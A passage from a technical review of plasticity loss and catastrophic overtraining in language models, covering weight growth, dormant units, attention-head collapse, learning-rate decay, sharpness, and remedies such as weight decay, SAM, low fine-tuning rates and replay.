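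For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the onset comes five times later, at about 9 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens. Even if all 8 billion of its weights counted towards P, its onset under this law would be at 10 trillion tokens, so the model should have been getting worse at learning for the last third of its pretraining.

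That conclusion extrapolates the power law far beyond the data. A 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large as the largest one tested, and 9 trillion tokens is 15 times the latest onset observed. If the power law holds at that size, the eight observations give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 34 trillion tokens for the onset. But it may not hold, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted other formulas that give quite different results for larger models.

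| Formula | Error when predicting a left-out model (tasks) | Onset at 1 billion parameters (trillions of tokens) | Onset at 7 billion parameters (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 17.9 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Straight line in P | 31.1 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of P | 24.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The power law predicted left-out models best, which supports using it within the tested range but is much weaker evidence that it holds at 7 billion parameters, where the formulas' predictions differ by a factor of 14. Llama-3-8B also differs from the test models in its data and training settings. The law does not predict how quickly plasticity declines after the onset, so a model could be well past that point and have lost almost none.

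### Evidence from larger models

Some evidence from models with at least a billion parameters agrees with the law. As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out, Springer and colleagues found worse fine-tuned performance in a 1-billion-parameter model after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Both findings fit the predicted onsets of 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger ones. However, Springer and colleagues measured performance after fine-tuning, which can fall because the model forgets more, even if it learns just as well.

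Other large-model results can't test the law because training was too short. The Pythia-1.4B checkpoints in the reasoning-curriculum study learned faster with more pretraining, but the later checkpoint had seen only 210 billion tokens, and the law predicts that a model of that size starts losing learning ability at about 2.4 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also mention a continual-learning study by Cho and colleagues (2026) that trained models of over a billion parameters on eight tasks. The 314-million-parameter model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained took 118 tasks to reach its turning point, so a null result after eight would be weak evidence that larger models avoid the loss.

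Making small networks larger reduces the loss of learning ability but does not eliminate it. Lyle and colleagues still found some loss after widening an image network until it filled a GPU's memory, and Dohare and colleagues found some in networks with 10,000 units per layer.

### Growing weights

Growing weights lower the effective learning rate, and in a network with normalization layers we can calculate by how much. A normalization layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so doubling all the weights θ that feed into it leaves the network's output f unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor c, so f(cθ) = f(θ).

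The gradient does change. A given adjustment makes half as much difference to weights that are twice as large, so their gradient is half the size:

∇f(cθ) = (1/c) ∇f(θ)

When normalisation makes a layer's output depend only on the direction of its weights, doubling the length of the weight vector halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as long and turns the weights only about a quarter as far, so learning is about four times slower. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, therefore define the effective learning rate for plain gradient descent as η/‖θ‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. It is η/‖θ‖ when the optimiser divides out the size of the gradient, as Adam roughly does.

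The weights grow partly because of the same property. Since rescaling them doesn't change the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to them, and a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. In plain gradient descent, each step increases ‖θ‖² by η²‖g‖², unless something else shrinks the weights.

To test whether growing weights cause the loss of plasticity, Lyle and colleagues trained a small image network on random labels and replaced all the labels 500 times, treating each set of labels as a new task. When the network used normalization, its weights grew, its gradients shrank and it got worse at learning new labels. They then repeated the experiment but scaled the weights back to their original length after each task. The rescaling didn't change the direction of the weights, so it preserved everything the network had learned. This network continued to learn as well as a new one for hundreds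 of tasks.

The rescaling result is good evidence that large weights cause the loss of learning ability in that network, because rescaling changes almost nothing else. The evidence is weaker in language models. Average weight size generally rose in the multilingual runs, but in the 53-million-parameter model it rose for seven cycles while learning was still improving. In the 106-million-parameter model it fell steadily between cycles 8 and 20, as learning got worse.

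Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also chose their learning rates by training new models on English, and they do not describe a separate search for older checkpoints. A higher rate might therefore have recovered some of the lost efficiency on Vietnamese.

Without normalization, gradients grow along with the weights and can make training unstable. The loss also becomes sharper as the weights grow, according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

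### Dormant units

A nearly inactive unit contributes little to the output and learns slowly, because the gradient for each of its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation. If enough units become inactive, the network has fewer working units for learning something new.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call a unit dormant if its average absolute activation is at most 1% of the average for its layer. Dormant units became more common in the 53- and 106-million-parameter models, mostly in the second-to-last layer, where they made up more than 95% of units in the 53-million model and nearly 80% in the 106-million model. But in the 12-million model, which lost more plasticity than either, the share of dormant units didn't rise after the fifth cycle, even though learning kept getting worse.

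A unit can also be active and still add little. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, so it acts as a linear unit. A count of dormant units doesn't include these units. Lyle and colleagues found that they become more common immediately after an abrupt change of task, as dead units do.

Normalization layers make growing weights a problem, but they can also protect against dead units. Normalization just before the unit links the units in a layer, so a dead one still receives a very small gradient through its neighbours. An optimiser such as Adam enlarges small gradients, which gives the unit a chance to recover.

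### Attention heads

In a transformer, attention heads decide how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. A head gives each of those tokens a weight p, and its weights sum to 1. How widely they are spread is measured by the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is zero if one token gets all the weight, and largest if every token gets the same.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call an attention head lazy if its average entropy is above 90% of the maximum, which is 6.92 in their test. Entropy that high is like spreading attention evenly over more than 500 tokens. A lazy head mostly computes an average of the text, so it can't pick out the information relevant to a particular token. They call a head collapsed if its entropy is below 10% of the maximum, which is like dividing attention between at most two tokens. These are often special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text,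 which carry little information.

A collapsed head is probably also hard to retrain. When a token's score rises slightly, its attention weight p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The gradient that would redirect a collapsed head's attention is therefore small.

Sometimes a whole layer collapsed or became lazy. The first layer of the 12-million-parameter model increasingly collapsed, and the eleventh layer of the 106-million model became lazy within a few cycles. The ninth layer of the 53-million model collapsed but later recovered. The share of collapsed heads rose over time in the 53-million model and fell in the 106-million model, although both lost plasticity. Lazy heads became more common before plasticity began to decline in the 106-million model, but after it began to decline in the 12-million model, so they can't have started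 the decline in the 12-million model.

### Several causes at once

Lyle and colleagues had already found the same lack of a consistent pattern in 128 reinforcement-learning agents. They compared each network's plasticity with the size of its weights, its number of inactive units and two measures of how varied its features and weight matrices were. Higher values of each of the four went with more plasticity on one task and less on another. Larger weights, for example, went with a greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images and a slightly smaller loss on MNIST digits.

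They concluded that a quantity whose correlation changes sign can't be a cause. That is too strong if there are several causes, since one can hide the effect of another. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss*, their later paper, supports this objection by identifying several mechanisms that operate independently, so blocking one still leaves the others. For example, dead units and large weights can each cause plasticity loss without the other.

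One of these causes, large target values, is unrelated to changing tasks. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random numbers with a large constant added to them. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new random numbers, even when the same constant was added to those. The features that encoded the constant seem to have become so strong that they overwhelmed the others.

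Another proposal is that the various symptoms all stem from the shape of the loss. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) report that as networks lose plasticity, the loss surface curves in fewer and fewer directions. They found that this change matched the decline in image tasks where earlier explanations failed. Curvature may be a better way to detect the problem, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't measure it, so we can't tell from their runs whether it would track the decline in language models.

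### Stronger weight decay

If growing weights are part of the problem, the simplest remedy is to shrink them during training. Weight decay does this by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, besides the usual update. Language models usually use λ = 0.1. At a learning rate of η = 0.0004, a weight that receives no gradient would take about 17,000 steps to halve, or about 1,700 with λ = 1.

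In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning. They used 20 tokens per parameter to pretrain most models and 140 for one group. The table gives the best λ they tried for the base model's loss, then the best for reasoning after fine-tuning.

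| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to about 0.5 also improved the base model, so better results after fine-tuning are unsurprising. The last row is more informative because raising λ made the base model worse. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet both of the worse base models did noticeably better on reasoning after fine-tuning. The base model's average accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell by only one point at λ = 0.3, but it fell from 61% to 56% at λ = 1.0.

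Han and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter models with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay on each of two datasets. Stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results when they compared each model at its best settings, so a poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the benefit.

They measure final performance on the new task, which depends on both what the base model already knows and how well it learns. They found that topic and sentiment were easier to read from the internal features of models with stronger weight decay, so those models may simply have started with more useful features. Stronger decay also made the attention matrices simpler and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, but the experiments don't show which of these changes helped, if any did.

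In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues did not follow a model through long training to see whether stronger weight decay delays the loss of learning ability. The multilingual models all used a weight decay of λ = 0.1, so raising λ in that experiment would be an obvious next test. The best value of λ fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as pretraining became seven times longer. They write that the effect of weight decay in much larger models remains an open question.

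### Resetting little-used units

Weight decay doesn't bring a dead unit back to life. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces the least useful units with new ones while training goes on. It scores each unit by

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

where h is the unit's activation and the sum is over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is nearly silent or if later layers ignore it.

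At intervals, the method picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. It would also score zero at first, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, the method replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 steps.

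In that experiment, an image classifier learned 100 classes, with five added at a time. With ordinary training, the network was 5% less accurate at the end than one trained from scratch on all 100. Shrink and perturb, the method from the warm-start experiments, reduced the gap, and continual backpropagation removed it. On the series of image pairs, a penalty on large weights was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, although continual backpropagation did better.

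However, weights can also be too small. In a simulated walking robot, the same kind of penalty limited the decline but shrank the weights so much that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Adding continual backpropagation worked better than using the penalty alone.

The studies disagree about whether normalization helps. Dohare and colleagues report that it made the loss of plasticity worse, while Lyle and colleagues found it among the most effective remedies. The analysis of effective learning rates suggests a reason for the disagreement, since normalization protects units but slows learning if the weights are free to grow. Consistent with this, Lyle and colleagues got robust results by combining normalization with weight decay. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, normalization restored performance in training but not reliably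 on test data. Restoring both required an additional method, such as pulling the weights towards their initial values.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest resetting units in language models too, but didn't try it. Their results give some reason for caution, because the 12-million model continued to get worse without gaining dormant units. Replacing units in the feedforward layers also wouldn't directly repair a collapsed or lazy attention head. To repair such heads, the researchers suggest adding noise to the weights or resetting individual weights, but they leave open whether either would work.

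## Fine-tuning successive checkpoints of one pretraining run

The multilingual runs measured how efficiently each checkpoint learned a new language. A developer who fine-tunes a base model also needs it to keep its old abilities, and longer pretraining may help with one and harm the other. Springer and colleagues therefore applied the same fine-tuning to many checkpoints from one pretraining run and compared the results. In a model with a billion weights, the last checkpoint was a worse starting point than an earlier one. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the extra tokens or the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, and the answer affects what developers should change.

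### The OLMo checkpoints

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned published intermediate checkpoints of three open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on two collections of sample answers, Anthropic-HH and TULU, and separately on LLaVA, a dataset that teaches a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the fine-tuning task. They then tested the fine-tuned models on ten standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, which the fine-tuning data did not target.

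Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges answers to instructions. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, its performance on these tests matched that of a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion.

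With fine-tuning on images, by contrast, longer pretraining kept raising the model's score on image questions but also made it lose more of its ability on text tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this extra loss outweighed the base model's improvement.

The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter models showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would not reach it until about 17.5 trillion tokens. The experiment therefore does not show whether larger models are immune or only need more pretraining before they decline.

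OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pretraining, so the later published checkpoints had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. To remove this difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models.

### Adding noise to the weights

These models had 15 to 90 million parameters and trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. Each run's own schedule lowered the learning rate to zero by the end, so models of the same size differed in how long they trained but not in their final learning rate. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter model. Its longest run used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

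The simplest test involved no fine-tuning. The researchers added random noise to the weights:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here Σ describes how widely the weights varied before training, and γ sets the strength of the noise. They then measured perplexity on C4 text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

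Noise of the same strength did more damage to models with longer pretraining, so these language models showed the same progressive sensitivity as the linear networks. Because random noise involves no new task, a conflict between old and new data can't explain the extra damage.

Early on, the base model improves faster than the damage grows, so the perplexity after adding noise still falls. Later, the improvement slows while the damage keeps growing, so the perplexity rises again, forming a U-shaped curve.

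The next table illustrates this with invented losses. In this example, the damage from a given change doubles when the number of tokens doubles, and a change twice as large does four times the damage, as it would near a smooth minimum.

| Pretraining tokens (billions) | Loss of base model | Loss after a small change | Loss after a change twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.04 |
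| 32 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| 64 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| 128 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 3.15 |

The base model improves in every row. After the small change, the best model is the one pretrained on 64 billion tokens, and after the larger change it is the one pretrained on 32 billion. The real models also reached the turning point earlier in pretraining when the noise was stronger. A developer who sees no overtraining after gentle fine-tuning may therefore still see it after fine-tuning that changes the weights more.

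### Fixed and tuned learning rates

Fine-tuning changes weights in particular directions, so it could be more or less harmful than random noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on six datasets, first with the same learning rates for every checkpoint. The damage to C4 perplexity again grew with longer pretraining. At high enough learning rates, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, and perplexity on the new task sometimes did the same.

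A developer could use a lower learning rate for a more fragile model, so the researchers also chose the best learning rate for the new task separately for each checkpoint. This removed some, but not all, of the harm from long pretraining.

| Fine-tuning data | Did long pretraining eventually worsen the new task? | Did it eventually worsen C4 perplexity after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | No | Yes |
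| StarCoder (Python code) | No | Yes |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | No | No |
| MR (positive and negative film reviews) | No | Yes |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (types of question) | Yes | No |

Most often, only old abilities got worse. TREC is the clearest case of a problem with the new task, because perplexity on TREC got worse but perplexity on C4 did not.

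The link between sharpness and damage helps explain why tuning works only some of the time. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage with the usual formula for a small shift near a minimum, ½d²κ, where d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is the curvature in that direction. If longer pretraining doubles κ, the damage stays the same only if d shrinks by about 30%. In the paper's tests on a 60-million-parameter model, the formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining or with high fine-tuning learning rates, so it is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

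The outcome depends on how far the model has to move to learn the new task. If the best fine-tuning learning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, both old and new abilities can keep improving. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task may improve while old abilities get worse. If it doesn't fall at all, both can get worse. A developer can choose a rate below the best one to protect old abilities, but the model then learns less of the new task.

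### The effect of the falling learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, agree that late checkpoints are easier to damage, but attribute this to the decay of the pretraining learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. Their argument starts from the limit that the learning rate places on sharpness.

Consider one weight w with the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent gives

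w ← (1 − ηh)w

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so each jump lands further away. Gradient descent can't settle in a valley whose curvature is above 2/η, which here is 20.

Training also tends to increase a neural network's sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Under a constant learning rate η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around that value, a regime called the edge of stability. If the learning rate then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit rises from 20 to 200 and sharpness can start increasing again.

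This account may not carry over exactly to language models, which train on small batches with optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive proof that language models follow the same pattern. They looked for evidence in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, two open models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. With this schedule, researchers can separate the effect of more tokens from that of a lower learning rate.

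Sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. The researchers then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each on Anthropic-HH and tested them on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting and the change in the model's internal features both jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate had begun to fall. The researchers measured the change in features by the angle between the main directions in which the model's activations varied before and after fine-tuning.

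Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues is impractical for models this large, so the researchers estimated sharpness by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this estimate closely followed the true largest eigenvalue. The method is also nearly the same as Springer and colleagues' noise test, so the two groups agree on how sensitivity changes during ordinary pretraining and disagree only about why.

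### From sharpness to forgetting

Sharpness could matter because it affects how much a model changes for each bit of progress on the new task. Suppose a fine-tuning step of length a lowers the loss on that task by ga − ½ha², where g is the slope and h the curvature along the step. If the same step shifts the internal features by ca, for some constant c, the shift per unit of progress is

c / (g − ½ha)

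The feature shift per unit of progress grows with the step length and the curvature. With c = g = h = 1, a step of 0.5 shifts the features by 1.33 per unit of progress, and a step of 1 shifts them by 2. Doubling the curvature while keeping the step at 0.5 also gives 2, so a sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues measured the feature shift and the gain in loss along individual fine-tuning steps in OLMo-1B. The shift grew roughly in proportion to the size of the step, while the gain grew more slowly, and later checkpoints behaved much like earlier ones fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. They also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher rates had lost more general ability, so the extra forgetting was not only a result of fitting the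 new data better.

The argument assumes that a model in a sharp region of the pretraining loss is also in a sharp region of the fine-tuning loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues on held-out pretraining and fine-tuning text, and found the same pattern in both.

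### Tokens or decay

Rofin and colleagues say their evidence linking learning-rate decay to sharpness is only correlational. Their one direct test did not show the expected effect. They continued pretraining two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint, taken after 3.8 million steps, for 2,000 more steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for one copy and fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps for the other. Sharpness should have risen in the second copy, but it followed a similar curve in both and fell slightly.

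They suggest that the run was too short or that switching to different web text disturbed the result. Both explanations are plausible. The decay lasted only about 2 billion tokens, and extending the run would have taken a lot more compute, since it had already run for more than 50 hours on four processors.

Yano and colleagues provide better causal evidence. They pretrained models with the same design and data but different learning-rate schedules. In their 1-billion-parameter model, schedules that lowered the rate led to two or three times the sharpness of a constant rate. One schedule held the rate constant until a late decay phase, and sharpness rose during that phase. A full-length decay appears to raise sharpness, though a short decay on unfamiliar data may not.

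Learning-rate decay may not explain all of progressive sensitivity. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate alone can't be the cause.

Longer pretraining runs might end up sharper because they spend more time at low learning rates. Under the cosine schedule used for these runs, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. High learning rates limit sharpness. If sharpness takes time to rise after the rate falls, longer runs will end up sharper even when they finish at the same rate. Watts and colleagues found that shortening the decay phase of a 60-million-parameter model reduced forgetting when the total number of tokens stayed the same.

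To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary the length of the constant phase while keeping the number of decay tokens fixed, then fine-tune every model. SmolLM3's long flat stretch suggests that training on more tokens at a constant learning rate adds little sensitivity, but it is only one model.

### More plastic or less plastic

Researchers describe these models in opposite ways. Watts and colleagues discuss overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, and Springer and colleagues present the two as closely related. Rofin and colleagues instead write that overtrained models are "shifted towards plasticity", meaning that they learn new features and forget old ones more readily.

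The disagreement is mostly about what to measure, since a model can change a great deal during fine-tuning and still end up worse. Springer and colleagues judge whether a model has become harder to fine-tune by the fine-tuned model's scores on the new task and on old ones. Rofin and colleagues measure how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes the model. They mostly report the training loss on the new task and deliberately leave aside the model's performance on new examples of it.

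| Measurement | Usual result with longer pretraining | Term in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the new task within a fixed budget | Sometimes worse, often not | Loss of plasticity, if worse |
| Performance on old tasks compared with the base model | More is lost | Catastrophic forgetting |
| Change caused by a fixed amount of noise or a fixed learning rate | Larger | Progressive sensitivity |
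| Final performance compared with that from an earlier checkpoint | Sometimes worse | Catastrophic overtraining |

Most of this evidence points to fragile models. TREC and RTE are exceptions, because the small models learned those tasks less well. OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score is ambiguous. Responding to instructions well takes general knowledge as well as the right style, so the score could fall because the model forgot more, even if it learned the style equally well.

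### Flatter base models

If sharpness makes models fragile, pretraining could aim for a flatter minimum. Watts and colleagues tried this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

where L is the pretraining loss. In words, SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. In practice, each step first moves the weights a short way uphill, computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the cost of a step, because it needs two gradients.

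The researchers pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, using either sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) or the standard optimiser, AdamW. They compared how much the models' pretraining loss rose after fine-tuning to the same loss on a new task. When they fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter models on code, pretraining loss rose by 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW but only 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. SAM's benefit grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

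Models pretrained with SAM forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so SAM's benefit didn't come only from slowing pretraining down, as early stopping does. The SAM models' weights also lay in flatter regions along the direction of fine-tuning, so the weights moving a shorter distance doesn't explain the benefit.

Using SAM only for the last 10% of pretraining steps, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit of using it throughout and added only about 10% to the compute. Watts and colleagues tested a version of this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens of selected data, a stage called mid-training, with either SAM or the original recipe.

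| Change to the OLMo-2-1B model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 40% |

The SAM model was slightly worse before these changes, averaging 42.9 on the benchmarks against 43.2. According to the paper's conclusion, SAM did not help with MusicPile, a music dataset. The results section reports that SAM helped on all four fine-tuning datasets, but gives no figure for MusicPile. The researchers don't know why the benefit depends on the data.

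Simpler changes to the learning rate had similar effects in the small models. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting even when they made the base model worse. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decay phase took up 20% of training, but the balance between learning and forgetting was best at 5%, the shortest decay tested.

Yano and colleagues tested removing the decay altogether. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with constant and decaying learning rates, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table compares the constant-rate result with the best result from any schedule that included a decay. Scores after fine-tuning are averages over several benchmarks.

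| Training before fine-tuning | Parameters | Difference in base model's loss | Difference in score after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 1 billion | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| Standard pretraining | 8 billion | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1 billion | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 8 billion | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 2 trillion tokens of pretraining | 1 billion | +0.048 | +0.7 |
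| 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | 1 billion | +0.055 | +1.4 |

The constant rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned model in every case. The gains are small, and a gain of 0.3 points would mean little alone, but they are consistent. Because the scores combine instruction following with general knowledge, they don't show whether the models learned more or forgot less.

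Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.709). The experiment compared only seven schedules at this size, so the correlation is weak evidence that sharpness caused the difference. The table also doesn't show whether a constant learning rate prevents overtraining, because it compares different schedules at a given length of pretraining rather than one schedule at different lengths.

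### Lower fine-tuning rates

Most developers start from a base model that someone else has trained, so they can change only the fine-tuning. The simplest option is to lower the learning rate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier reports of severe forgetting came partly from learning rates that were too high. It recommends about 0.000001, whereas many of the earlier studies used 0.000005 or 0.00002.

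They tested this on MedCalc, where a model calculates medical scores from patient notes, and ESCI, where it rates how well a product matches a shopping query. The low rate preserved far more of the models' ability in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and in most cases gave about the same performance on the new task. When ESCI models were trained on only the final label, without written reasoning, a rate of 0.000005 worked about as well. The researchers attribute this to the labels containing fewer tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, since those tokens cause the largest updates.

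Their theory also indicates a limit. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, they bound the rise in loss on old text by

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ measures the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The formula gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that some forgetting must remain. In the experiments, though, the low rate did not always prevent forgetting, and in some cases it noticeably reduced performance on the new task.

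Lin and colleagues also tried giving less weight to unlikely tokens. Averaged across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on MedCalc at the low learning rate gave 53.4% accuracy on the new task and 69.2% on general benchmarks. With reweighting, the models kept more of their general ability, scoring 71.7%, but learned the new task less well, scoring 50.1%.

These experiments did not compare checkpoints from different points in pretraining. A low learning rate should help a fragile model most, but Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each OLMo-1B checkpoint and still found a decline.

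### Replaying pretraining data

Another option is to mix some of the pretraining data into fine-tuning. Researchers normally use this method, called replay, to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also improve performance on the new task.

Researchers pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In the version with replay, some fine-tuning steps used fresh web text, and the researchers shortened pretraining by the same number of steps to keep the total constant. For the version without replay, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the fine-tuning data.

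They express the benefit as the amount of new data that fine-tuning without replay would have needed to reach the same loss. With the best amount of replay, this was 1.87 times as much for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. For instructions, replay was therefore worth about 3.5 million extra tokens. (A figure caption gives 1.87 for mathematics, but the main results assign it to instructions.)

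Replay also helped Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, raising accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation task and by up to 2% on questions in Basque. Meta has not released the original pretraining data, so Kotha and Liang replayed similar public data. If half the steps are replay, fine-tuning takes twice as many steps to cover the same new data, but it usually needs so little compute that this doesn't matter.

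Replay helped most when the new kind of data had been absent from pretraining. When 75% of it had already appeared there, replay no longer helped with code and sometimes did harm. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset. Neither explanation requires the base model to be overtrained. Their experiments did not measure forgetting or compare different lengths of pretraining, so they do not show that replay fixes overtraining.

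Kotha and Liang also tried training on the old and new data under a single learning-rate schedule, without letting the rate fall to zero and raising it again for fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this made the new data 2.8 times as effective for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. These gains are much larger than those from replay alone, but a developer can't get them from a finished base model. They therefore ask companies to release the weights and the optimiser's running averages from before the final decay, and Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained without that decay.

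## Which features a pretrained model prefers to use

Checkpoint experiments compare the scores of fine-tuned models, which don't show what rules the models learned. To find out which rules a pretrained model prefers, researchers fine-tune it on data that fits more than one rule, as with the red triangles and blue squares, and then test it on cases where those rules give different answers.

### Training on ambiguous sentences

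In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tests of this kind for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. In one test, the model sorts sentences into two classes, and every training example fits both a grammatical rule (whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form) and a surface rule (whether the sentence contains "the").

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
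|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

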